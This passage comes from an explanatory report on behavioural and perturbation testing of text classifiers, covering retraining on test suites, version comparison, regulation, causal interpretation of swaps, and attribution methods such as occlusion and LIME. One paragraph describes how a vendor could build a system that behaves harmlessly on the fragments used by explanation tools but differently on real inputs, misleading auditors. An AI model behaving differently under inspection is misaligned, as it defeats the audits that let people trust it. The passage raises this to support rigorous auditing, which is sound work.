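- They also left out whole classes of behaviour, such as everything to do with negation.

Minimum functionality tests have labels, so the researchers could use them like any other training data. For invariance tests, they trained the model to output matching probabilities for the original and perturbed texts.

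To summarise each result, they combined the average pass rate on the suite, $s$, with the score on ordinary held-out data, $a$:

$$G = \frac{2sa}{s + a}.$$

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. The table gives $G$ in per cent for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

| Task | Before training on tests | Behaviours in the training tests | Behaviours left out | Classes left out |
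|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

A team that tested only the behaviours it had trained on would see a large improvement in every task. For sentiment, the score rose from 72.9 to 93.9, which corresponds to the pass rate rising from about 61% to 97%. But in reading comprehension, performance barely improved on behaviours that the researchers had left out of training, and the score for left-out classes fell.

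Sentiment did best, possibly because training on the suite taught the model to use a neutral label, which many of the tests needed. The film reviews in its ordinary training data have no such label, so training on almost any part of the suite could help with the rest.

Training on the tests alone after the ordinary training was riskier. The reading model still did well on the suite, but its exact-match score on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of the reading models had learned to answer ordinary questions and invariance tests with the first word of the text, a full stop or nothing, which is enough to pass most invariance tests.

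A sentiment model learned a similar shortcut when the researchers left out the minimum functionality tests. It labelled 95% of film reviews negative but only 0.3% of the sentences in those tests, although nearly half of each set was negative. Mixing in ordinary data mostly prevented such collapses. With the mixture, sentiment accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.8%, a difference of four sentences in a test set of 436.

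Fixing one behaviour can also break a similar one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are the same question, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained on only one kind of pair may learn that every pair with swapped names gets the same label, and then get the other kind wrong.

Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods available in 2023. They used BERT, and a larger model might generalise better. Later experiments by Cho and colleagues don't answer that question. They mention focused fine-tuning as a way to act on failures, but they only tested for failures and didn't retrain any model.

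The mixture is the safer starting point for an airline that retrains its classifier. The airline can keep whole classes of behaviour out of the training data and test the retrained model on them, because good results on the trained behaviours are weak evidence of how the model handles others. It should also measure accuracy on ordinary messages again.

### Monitoring after release

The number of errors can rise even if the classifier stays the same. During a strike, the share of messages in capitals might rise from 0.2% to 1%. Without human sorting, the cost of those errors would then rise from £320 to £1,600 a day. The airline should therefore keep tracking how often such features appear in its messages and recalculate its exposure when the frequencies change.

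The airline also needs to find errors that its test suite doesn't cover. Staff will notice some when they move messages between queues, but a complaint may sit in the general queue for days before anyone reads it, and some staff won't record the correction. Checking a small random sample from both queues each week gives a better estimate of the error rate. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and for the airline a useful outcome is whether the customer had to write again.

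### Comparing two versions of a model

When the vendor offers a new version, the airline should run the same cases on both and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version fails 60 of the 2,000 typo tests and the new one fails 48:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,922 | 18 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 30 |

The new version fixes 30 cases and breaks 18. A fair coin tossed 48 times would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the result is weak evidence of an overall improvement.

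The 18 new failures, which software engineers call regressions, deserve a closer look. Suppose that the 30 fixed cases were all general messages, and that 12 of the 18 new failures send complaints to the general queue. The cost of errors in these tests then rises from £177 to £633, even though the number of failures falls. Someone should read every regression before the airline accepts the update. (If the system's answers vary between runs, some regressions may disappear when the team repeats the test.)

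The team also has to compare the two versions' answers to the same unaltered messages and have people judge a sample of the disagreements, because comparing only passes and failures can miss new errors. For example, the old version might put both the original and misspelled forms of a complaint in the right queue, while the new version puts both in the wrong one. Both versions would pass the invariance test.

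A supplier may withdraw the old version on the day it releases the new one, or update the model without telling anyone. The airline should store the old version's outputs so it can still compare the two. It can also send the same few hundred messages through the system each day and investigate if the answers change more than usual. After a confirmed update, it should rerun the full suite.

The Federal Reserve guidance takes a similar position on bought models. The agencies accept that a bank may never receive the vendor's code, data or methodology, but still recommend that it validate the product and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose.

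### What companies have documented

First-hand accounts of companies using these tests are scarce. The Microsoft team that tried CheckList reported finding new bugs and planned to keep using it, but the study didn't track whether customers later saw fewer errors.

Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH for developers as well as researchers. The user supplies unlabelled texts, a prompt for the task and a choice of metamorphic relations. LLMORPH works with any model available through OpenAI's API, usually makes two or three calls per text, and saves the results in a file. Developers can add their own tasks and relations, so a company could use it to test a model it has fine-tuned. The evaluation used public datasets and provides no evidence about what happens when a company adopts the tool.

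Neither study compares failures in production before and after a team started testing, so the size of the benefit to customers is unknown. A company could measure it fairly easily. The airline could send a random half of its messages to the repaired classifier and the rest to the old one, then have staff check a sample from each without knowing which version had sorted each message.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

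In the European Union, robustness is a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes tools for screening job applicants but probably not an airline's message sorter. The AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people, which seems to cover typos. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers inputs designed to make the model fail.

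Article 15 of the EU AI Act instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or prescribe a test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets these dates:

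| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the dates above | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems on the market before their compliance date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The timetable changed partly because the technical standards were late.

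Those standards matter because a company that follows them can obtain a "presumption of conformity", as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* explains. Regulators will then start by assuming that the company meets the corresponding legal requirement. DIN, the German standards body, lists the European standard on accuracy and robustness, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as a draft, and says that work on a separate part about accuracy began only on 4 August 2026.

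The international series ISO/IEC 24029 also covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove properties of a network. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which are closer to what a behavioural test suite provides. In June 2026, ISO still listed Part 3 as a draft, although its members had finished voting on it. The series is about how to assess robustness, so a vendor that cites it should also state which property it assessed and the result.

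The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations show that a system is valid and reliable, document how far that evidence generalises, and monitor the system in production.

US banks have more detailed guidance, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies recommend more rigorous testing for models that matter more to the business, and review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. The guidance isn't binding, and a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it, but regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

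The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that trains a conventional complaint classifier should probably follow it, but one that prompts a large language model to do the same job is outside its scope. The risk to customers may be the same, and the agencies say that a bank's own risk management should cover the excluded tools. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

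### Putting a test result in a contract

Because the law and standards leave the acceptable failure rate open, the airline has to agree one with its vendor. A promise that the classifier is "robust to spelling errors" would be hard to enforce. A more useful clause might read:

> The test uses at least 2,000 messages containing typos, drawn at random from the previous month's traffic. The upper end of the 95% interval for how often correcting the typos changes the assigned queue must be below 1.7%.

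The contract should also require notice of updates, give the airline time to test a new version while the old one is still available, and set out what happens if a version fails. The airline should draw fresh messages for each test and keep them from the vendor until the test is over, so the vendor can't train on them.

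## What a perturbation result says about why a model answered

Someone who asks why the airline's classifier changed its label from negative to neutral when Denver replaced San Jose may want to know any of four things:

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which change to the input would have altered the output? | Writing "Denver" instead of "San Jose" |
| Which general feature does the model respond to? | Names of hub airports, which appear mostly in routine queries |
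| What computation produced the output? | A group of units in the network responded to "Denver" and lowered the score for "negative" |
| What in training caused this? | Most of the training tweets that named Denver were questions about connections |

A swap test shows directly whether a particular change to the input changes the output, at least for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text. To identify the general feature behind that change, the tester needs many more edits, chosen to rule out other explanations.

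Perturbation tests reveal much less about the computation. They can rule out some candidates, since a classifier whose answer depends on the city can't be deleting city names before it processes the text, but many candidates will remain. As for training, the tests can only suggest where to look. Only the vendor can check the suggestion, by retraining the model without the tweets about connections. It would have to do this several times, because the random seed also affects what a model relies on.

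### One swap changes several things

Ribeiro and colleagues list a tweet that asks JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba. When they replaced Cuba with Canada, at least one of the five models they tested failed the invariance test. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a view about the two countries, but the swap changes several things at once:

- **The place.** One is a Caribbean island and the other is not.
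- **The frequency of the word.** "Canada" probably appears more often in the English text that models learn from.
- **The associations.** News stories connect Cuba with sanctions and exile more often than they do Canada.
- **The sense of the sentence.** Scheduled flights from the United States to Cuba stopped for about half a century, so an airline could hope to be first. No airline can now be the first to fly to Canada.

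Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. A tester who wants to change one variable has to change the wording, which introduces other differences. The model might also have answered differently after any change to the text, whatever the change was.

### Comparing the swap with a harmless edit

Yang and colleagues compared the effect of changing a patient's gender with the effect of rewording the question. Using 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient, they found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% when they swapped the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The 14.9% is therefore poor evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

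The harmless edit has to be about as large as the edit under test. When paraphrases changed 5% of a text's tokens, a small Llama model changed its advice on whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases. When they changed 60%, the figure was 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore match the share of changed tokens and compare the two edits on each prompt:

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'').$$

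Here $p_i$ is the original prompt, $p_i'$ has the targeted edit, $p_i''$ has the paraphrase, and $d$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities moved. If the average of $\Delta_i$ is clearly above zero, the targeted edit moved those probabilities more than rewording would.

They applied this comparison to the MedPerturb data, from which earlier researchers had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style. Only 5 of 120 tests reached significance, none of them for gender. All five were for colourful language on the smaller of two Llama models.

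In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than the model's random variation, but in 12 of those 14 the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Rerunning the unaltered prompt would therefore not have been a sufficient control, because it separates an edit's effect from randomness but not from a general sensitivity to wording.

These results don't prove that gender had no effect. The experiment used only 100 patient descriptions and a strict significance threshold, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. But the method can detect a real effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. In a larger test on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds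 that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by about 0.5. That rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds varied widely between biographies, but the shift was consistent enough to rule out chance.

If swapping a patient's gender changes the model's advice, the advice is unreliable whatever the cause. The baseline matters when the clinic decides what to fix, because training the model to ignore gender would achieve little if any rewording changes its advice just as much.

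### Separating the possible causes

A tester can design edits that change some of the features of the Cuba tweet and leave others alone:

| Edit | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Cuba" to "Cuba, New York" (a small town) | The place and its associations | The word "Cuba" |
| "Cuba" to "the largest island in the Caribbean" | The wording | The place |
| "you guys" to "you all" | The wording elsewhere | Everything about the country |
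| Delete "be the first to", then swap Cuba and Canada | The country | How much sense the sentence makes |

To separate frequency from associations, the tester needs groups of names. They can count how often each country's name appears in a large public collection of text, and have people rate whether its associations are troubled or untroubled. They then pick several countries for each combination and put every name into a few hundred tweets. Suppose the average probability of "positive" comes out like this (the figures are made up):

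| | Untroubled associations | Troubled associations |
|---|---|---|
| Common names | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Rare names | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Troubled associations lower the score by 0.18 in both rows, and rarity lowers it by 0.03 in both columns. If swapping two names from the same group also moves the average by about 0.03, only the associations have an effect larger than that variation. A single swap from a rare name with troubled associations to a common name without them would have shown a difference of 0.21, with no way to divide it between the two causes.

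Some doubts would remain after this experiment. Frequency in public text is a proxy for frequency in the vendor's training data, which the tester can't see. Countries also differ in region, wealth and the number of tokens in their names, and there are only about 200 of them, so the tester can't match them on everything. Invented countries would solve the frequency problem, but they have no associations until someone writes a description into the tweet, which is a much bigger edit than changing a name.

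"Troubled associations" is also the tester's label, and the model may respond to something narrower, such as words that often appear in stories about sanctions. And an average over hundreds of tweets may not explain the model's answer to the one about JetBlue.

### Cues that cover for each other

An edit that changes too much can make a model look sensitive to the wrong thing. An edit that changes too little can miss a cue that the model does use. Suppose a classifier answers "yes, this is a complaint" if a message contains the word "refund" or the word "unacceptable", and a customer uses both:

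| Cues in the message | Classifier that needs either cue | Classifier that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" and "unacceptable" | yes | yes |
| "refund" only | yes | no |
| "unacceptable" only | yes | no |
| neither | no | no |

Suppose a classifier needs only one of two cues, "refund" or "unacceptable", and a message contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the answer, but deleting both does. A tester who deletes one word at a time will therefore report no sensitivity to the only two words that matter.

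Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024) explains it in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

Trying every combination of deletions would solve the problem for a few cues, but ten candidate words have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. Mueller recommends adding cues as well as removing them, which takes fewer tests. If a tester inserts "refund" into a message with neither word, the classifier that needs only one of the cues changes its answer. The classifier that needs both would not change its answer when either cue is inserted alone, but deleting either one from a message that has both would reveal the dependence.

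Access to probabilities also helps. Suppose the classifier adds up its evidence, with $A$ and $B$ equal to 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't:

$$\text{log-odds of "complaint"} = 3A + 3B - 2.$$

The probability is 98% with both cues, 73% with one, and 12% with neither. Removing one cue never changes the label, but the drop from 98% to 73% shows that the cue affects the probability. Mueller, who is mainly concerned with redundant parts inside a network, says that effects in neural networks usually add up in this way. As of 2024, nobody had shown a case in a large language model where several parts were exactly redundant. Redundancy is common in the text itself, since angry customers tend to repeat their complaints.

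*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that overdetermination is a problem for every method that infers causes from interventions, including methods used on brains, and treats it as a reason to design better controls. A test report can accurately state that no single deletion changed the answer, but it doesn't follow that the model does not use the deleted words.

### The same answers from different computations

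Suppose the tester tries all four combinations of "refund" and "unacceptable" and now knows exactly how the two cues affect the answer. Two different programs would produce these results:

- One program searches for "refund", stops if it finds it, and otherwise searches for "unacceptable".
- The other counts how many of the two words appear and answers "yes" if the count is above zero.

They agree on every possible combination, so no further test of these inputs and outputs can show which one is running.

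Trained networks can differ in this way too. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read six binary digits and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 networks answered correctly on all 64 possible sequences. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the running answer. They let a network read one sequence, replaced the values of some units with values from another sequence, and checked whether the output followed the replacement. In ten networks, replacing two units was enough for the output to follow more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units, and one needed four.

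He and colleagues also built a pair of systems by hand, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input when read after a fixed delay of two steps. A tester who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials they run. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. The match holds only at that delay, so reading the outputs at another time might also reveal a difference.

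Larger models show a similar pattern, though researchers can't test them on every input. Three language models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each needed three.

These counts show that the networks organise their computation differently, but two networks could spread the same procedure over different numbers of units. Looking inside a network doesn't always reveal which procedure it uses either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that a very small network had many parts that could each do the whole task, and that each part had several valid interpretations.

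A suite covers only a sample of possible messages, and each classifier's computation determines how it handles the rest. If two classifiers agreed on every possible message, the airline could use either. But one might have learned a separate adjustment for each of the forty cities in the test, while the other learned a rule about hub airports. They could then agree on all forty cities and disagree when the airline opens a new hub.

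### What CheckList's failures show about shortcuts

Ribeiro and colleagues went beyond counting failures when they tested BERT and RoBERTa on duplicate questions. Both models had scored above humans on the benchmark but failed many simple tests, and the paper concludes that they probably owe their accuracy to shortcuts. It gives an example, "anchoring on named entities too strongly", based on these tests:

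| Change to a pair of questions | Expected result | BERT failures (%) | RoBERTa failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a name in both questions with the same new name | Same answer as before | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Replace a name in only one question | Not duplicates | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| Keep the first word and the names, rewrite the rest | Not duplicates | 30.0 | 32.8 |

A model that had mastered the task would not fail so many easy cases, so it is reasonable to conclude that something else accounts for part of its benchmark score.

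The claim that the models rely too heavily on names is weaker. When a test kept the names and rewrote the rest, the models still called nearly a third of the pairs duplicates, which supports the claim. But a model that relied too heavily on names should easily reject a pair in which only one name has changed, and both models failed that test at about the same rate. There they seem to have given names too little weight. A model that mostly counted shared words might fail both tests. A tester could compare the two explanations by building pairs in which the names match or differ and, independently, the other words mostly match or mostly differ.

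The test that replaces a name in both questions changes several things at once, as does the swap from Cuba to Canada. In the published example, Hillary Clinton becomes Nicole Perez in two questions about going to jail. This replaces a famous politician with a private person, so the change in the answer might come from fame, politics or the particular name.

The same paper says that CheckList can't be directly used for "non-behavioral issues", including lack of interpretability. This is consistent with the claim about shortcuts if "shortcut" means a pattern in how the answers depend on the inputs, which more perturbations can test for. But the paper's caveat applies if the word means a particular computation inside the model, because failure rates can't establish that.

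### Estimating the effect of a concept

Swapping words works poorly for studying an idea such as "the food was bad", because reviewers can express it in many ways. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had people make the edits. They collected 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked workers to rewrite each one as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different. Each rewrite changed only one of these aspects, by making it good, making it bad or leaving it out. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

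The result was 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers checked what each text said about each aspect, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

For a model $f$ and a concept that changes from $c$ to $c'$, the estimated effect is the average difference over the $n$ pairs of reviews that differ in that concept:

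$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{c'}) - f(x_i^{c})\right].$$

The researchers can calculate the same average from the workers' star ratings and compare the two. The table shows the change in stars when an aspect goes from bad to good:

| Aspect | Workers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
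| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, and both rank the aspects in the same order. But BERT gave service about 45% more weight than people did, and ambiance about 37% more. BERT's figures varied by only a few hundredths across five random seeds, too little to explain those gaps, though the two sets of effects may cover somewhat different reviews. For a company that uses star predictions to rank restaurants, this comparison is more useful than a failure rate because it shows which aspects the model overweights and by how much.

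The edits still change more than the intended aspect. Many workers rewrote large parts of a review to change one aspect, so each figure is an average over the wordings they chose. The figures also cover only the four concepts the researchers picked.

The dataset was built mainly to test explanation methods, which are meant to measure how much each concept matters to a model's output. Abraham and colleagues compared six of them, four of which needed the model's weights or control over its training, with a simple baseline that needed only black-box access. To estimate the effect of changing the food in a review to bad, the baseline found another review with bad food and otherwise similar aspects, and compared the model's outputs on the two. On BERT, no method beat the baseline, though one tied with it at predicting the direction of the effects. The comparison was a little uneven, because the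 baseline was given the change to predict and several of the methods weren't, but methods with access to the model's weights still did worse than simple matching at predicting how the model responds to its inputs.

Later researchers have extended this approach to large language models. *LIBERTy* (2026) replaces the human editors with a language model that writes texts from a fully specified causal graph. Changing one concept in the graph also changes whatever depends on it, and the model then writes the text that would have resulted. These counterfactuals are exact, but only under the causal graph the researchers designed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that change a model's answers with the concepts its written explanations imply were important. If a patient's gender changes the answer but never appears in the explanation, the explanation is incomplete.

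### Predicting which kinds of noise do damage

Another line of work asks why a model copes with some kinds of noise better than others. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, proposed that a perturbation does more damage if the model can easily learn to recognise it. They measured this "learnability" as follows:

1. Give every training text a random label, 0 or 1, that has nothing to do with its content.
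2. Perturb some of the texts labelled 1, for example by adding typos.
3. Train the model to predict the random labels. The perturbation is the only useful clue.
4. Take new texts labelled 1 and measure the model's accuracy on them with the perturbation and without it. Learnability is the difference.

A model that has fully learned to spot typos will label every text with typos 1 and every clean text 0, so its accuracy on the new texts is 100% with typos and 0% without. All the models reached this maximum difference when the researchers perturbed every text labelled 1. The researchers therefore repeated the training with smaller shares of those texts perturbed, down to one in a thousand, and combined the results into one score.

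Separately, they trained four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on clean texts with the real labels and measured how much accuracy each model lost when they perturbed the test set. They used eight perturbations and three datasets. Learnability and robustness were negatively correlated, as expected if learnable perturbations do more damage. The rank correlations were −0.64 on IMDB film reviews, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on duplicate questions. On the film reviews, the most learnable perturbation on average was replacing letters with digits ("qui3t"), and the least learnable was adding or removing spaces.

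Learnability also predicted how much a model would gain from training on perturbed texts, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. A team could use learnability to decide which kinds of noise to include in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that learnability causes the lack of robustness. A simpler explanation is that some perturbations disrupt the text more than others. Replacing letters with digits breaks familiar words into unusual tokens, which would make the change easy to spot and the words hard to recognise. The correlations also rest on about 30 combinations of model and perturbation per dataset, which reuse the same few models and perturbations.

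The method doesn't apply to the airline's city swaps. It requires perturbations that can be detected in the altered text, and nothing in a message that names Denver shows that it used to name San Jose. It also requires training the model repeatedly, which a buyer of a commercial service can't do. Where it does apply, it helps explain why typos as a class do more harm than extra punctuation, but not why a particular typo changed a particular answer.

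### Whether an account of input effects is an explanation

A defender of perturbation testing could reply that a tester who can reliably say which changes to a message alter the answer has already explained that answer. People often explain things this way. A doctor can explain a rash by pointing to penicillin without describing the immune response, and a customer who was refused a refund mostly wants to know what would have changed the decision. Abraham and colleagues similarly define the explanation of a model as an estimate of how concepts affect its output.

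More detail about a computation doesn't always make an explanation better. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that every network has a trivial explanation for every output: the complete record of the calculation. This record is a proof that the input gives the output, but it may run to billions of multiplications, and nobody would learn anything from reading it.

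The reply is right about the questions it addresses. An account of input effects can show what would have changed an answer and, with good controls, which feature the model responds to. A sensitivity profile shows less. From a failure rate for location swaps, the airline can learn how often the problem occurs, but not which cities cause it or which way they shift the answer.

The airline can check whether it has found an explanation by predicting new results. It might write down the rule that troubled associations lower the score by about 0.18, pick countries that weren't in the original experiment, and predict their scores before running the test. The rule explains something about the model if the predictions hold, but only summarises the first set of results if they fail.

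Even a rule that passes this test covers only the kinds of input the airline has checked it on. The vendor's engineers also can't work out from the rule whether to repair the classifier by removing some of the training tweets, adding new ones or changing the network, because two classifiers that follow the same rule may need different repairs. Swapping more country names will not show which repair this classifier needs.

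## Explaining a model from outside and from inside

Designing edits by hand, as in the experiment with country names, can take days. A company that has to give a reason for each decision needs a faster method, so it automates the edits. Its software removes parts of a text and measures how the model's output changes. It then gives each word a score, called an attribution, for how much difference it made, and highlights the words with the largest scores.

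### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion removes one token $t$ at a time from a text $x$ and records how far the model's probability for its original answer falls:

$$a_t = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } t).$$

Suppose the airline's classifier gives "The crew was not good" a 90% probability of being negative. The table has made-up probabilities for three shorter versions of the sentence, and two columns for a second method, LIME.

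| Text | Probability of "negative" | Weight in LIME | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew was not good | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The crew was good | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| The crew was not | 0.65 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| The crew was | 0.30 | 1/4 | 0.10 |

Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.80 and removing "good" lowers it by 0.25. These drops are the words' occlusion scores. A text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ calls to the model. Because occlusion removes only one word at a time, two redundant cues can both score near zero.

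LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the first author of CheckList and two colleagues published in 2016, removes several words at once:

1. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per word.

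If $z_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME looks for the coefficients $b_0, b_1, \ldots$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\left[f(z) - b_0 - \sum_j b_j z_j\right]^2,$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the weight of copy $z$. If only "not" and "good" can go missing, the best fit to the four texts in the table is

$$0.10 + 0.65\,z_{\text{not}} + 0.10\,z_{\text{good}}.$$

LIME scores "good" at 0.10, less than half its occlusion score. The word raises the probability of "negative" by 0.25 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.20 when "not" is absent. LIME averages the two effects, and with these weights the first counts twice as much as the second. Occlusion measures only the first. Both scores are correct, but a user who sees the word highlighted is unlikely to know which score the highlight represents.

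The formula also fits badly in places. It puts "The crew was" at 0.10, while the classifier gave it 0.30. A linear formula can't represent the way "not" reverses the effect of "good", so a user of LIME should check how closely the formula matches the model before relying on its coefficients.

### Text that nobody would write

Few customers would send the message "The crew was not". When the software deletes "good", the probability may fall because the word mattered, or because the classifier handles broken sentences badly. Putting something in the gap avoids the broken sentence, but the score then depends on the replacement. Here are some more made-up figures for the same message:

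| What replaces "good" | Probability of "negative" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| A mask token | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "friendly" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "bad" | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Each score measures the importance of "good" relative to an alternative. Replacing it with "friendly" tests whether this particular compliment mattered, and replacing it with "bad" tests whether the choice between praise and criticism did. The mask token is the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its initial training. A classifier's later training on real messages usually doesn't include this token, so the classifier may react to its unfamiliarity, even though the token looks neutral. Most chat models have no such token.

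A tester can reduce the dependence on one replacement by asking a language model for $m$ words that fit the gap and averaging over them:

$$a_t = f(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(x \text{ with } t \text{ replaced by } w_k).$$

This takes about $m$ times as many calls, and the score now depends on which words the language model supplies. Crude replacements are good enough for some purposes. Chen and Besenk found that masking words one at a time was the best of the attribution methods they tried for choosing which words to edit in a test.

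Unnatural inputs also allow cheating. Casper, Ezell and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that adversaries can exploit black-box explanation methods to produce misleading explanations for harmful decisions. For example, a vendor could build a system that recognises fragments such as "The crew was not" and scores them by a harmless rule, but scores complete messages by a different one. The explanation would then describe only the harmless rule.

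### Whether the highlighted word stays the same

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, measured how often an explanation changes after a slight edit to the text. They assumed that the company using the model had only black-box access, with outputs that included label probabilities.

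They took 200 texts from each of three datasets (SST-2, AG News and IMDB) and applied six perturbations: swapping letters, deleting letters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling words within a small window, and translating the text into German and back. Each perturbation had three levels of severity, which for all but the translations meant changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the letters or words. With six models, this made 64,800 cases. In each case they ran deletion-based occlusion on the original and the perturbed text, and counted a flip if the highest-scoring word was different.

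| Model | Top word flipped (%) | Top word flipped, among cases with the same label (%) | Label unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5 | 47.1 | 99.2 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5 | 46.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 14.7 | 12.5 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.0 | 13.3 | 96.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 11.9 | 10.5 | 96.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.3 | 7.5 | 98.5 |

On average, the four larger models had a flip rate 73% lower than that of BERT and RoBERTa. Deleting words caused the most flips in the two small models (83%, against 20% in the larger ones), while synonyms and back-translation caused flips in 2% to 3% of cases in either group. Zhang and colleagues report that when Workday used such models to screen personnel and compliance cases, auditors objected to the smaller ones because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

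The comparison mixes differences in architecture and size, as the researchers acknowledge. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once, while the others are decoders, which generate text word by word. The smallest decoder is also more than fifty times the size of either encoder.

Ties also make the figures hard to interpret. When several words tie for the highest score, the method picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. Suppose a large model gives "negative" a probability that rounds to 100%, and still does whichever word is removed. Every word then scores zero, and the method picks the leftmost. If the same thing happens after a typo, the study records a stable explanation. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many ties they had. They checked that the gap between the groups remains when the label stays the same, but that check doesn't remove ties.

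The results for RoBERTa are also strange, because it kept its label in practically every case, even though some of the texts had lost a fifth of their words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would do this too, and tiny, meaningless differences between its scores would keep changing the top word. The researchers give no accuracy figures and don't describe how they trained the two encoders for these tasks, so a reader can't rule out this explanation. A buyer who repeats the test should record accuracy and ties as well as the flip rate.

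The researchers also tried LIME on 180 cases with BERT. The top word flipped in 74.4% of them, compared with 58.9% with occlusion. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoder and not from occlusion. But they didn't run LIME on a decoder, and LIME's random sampling can add instability.

### Stable explanations and faithful ones

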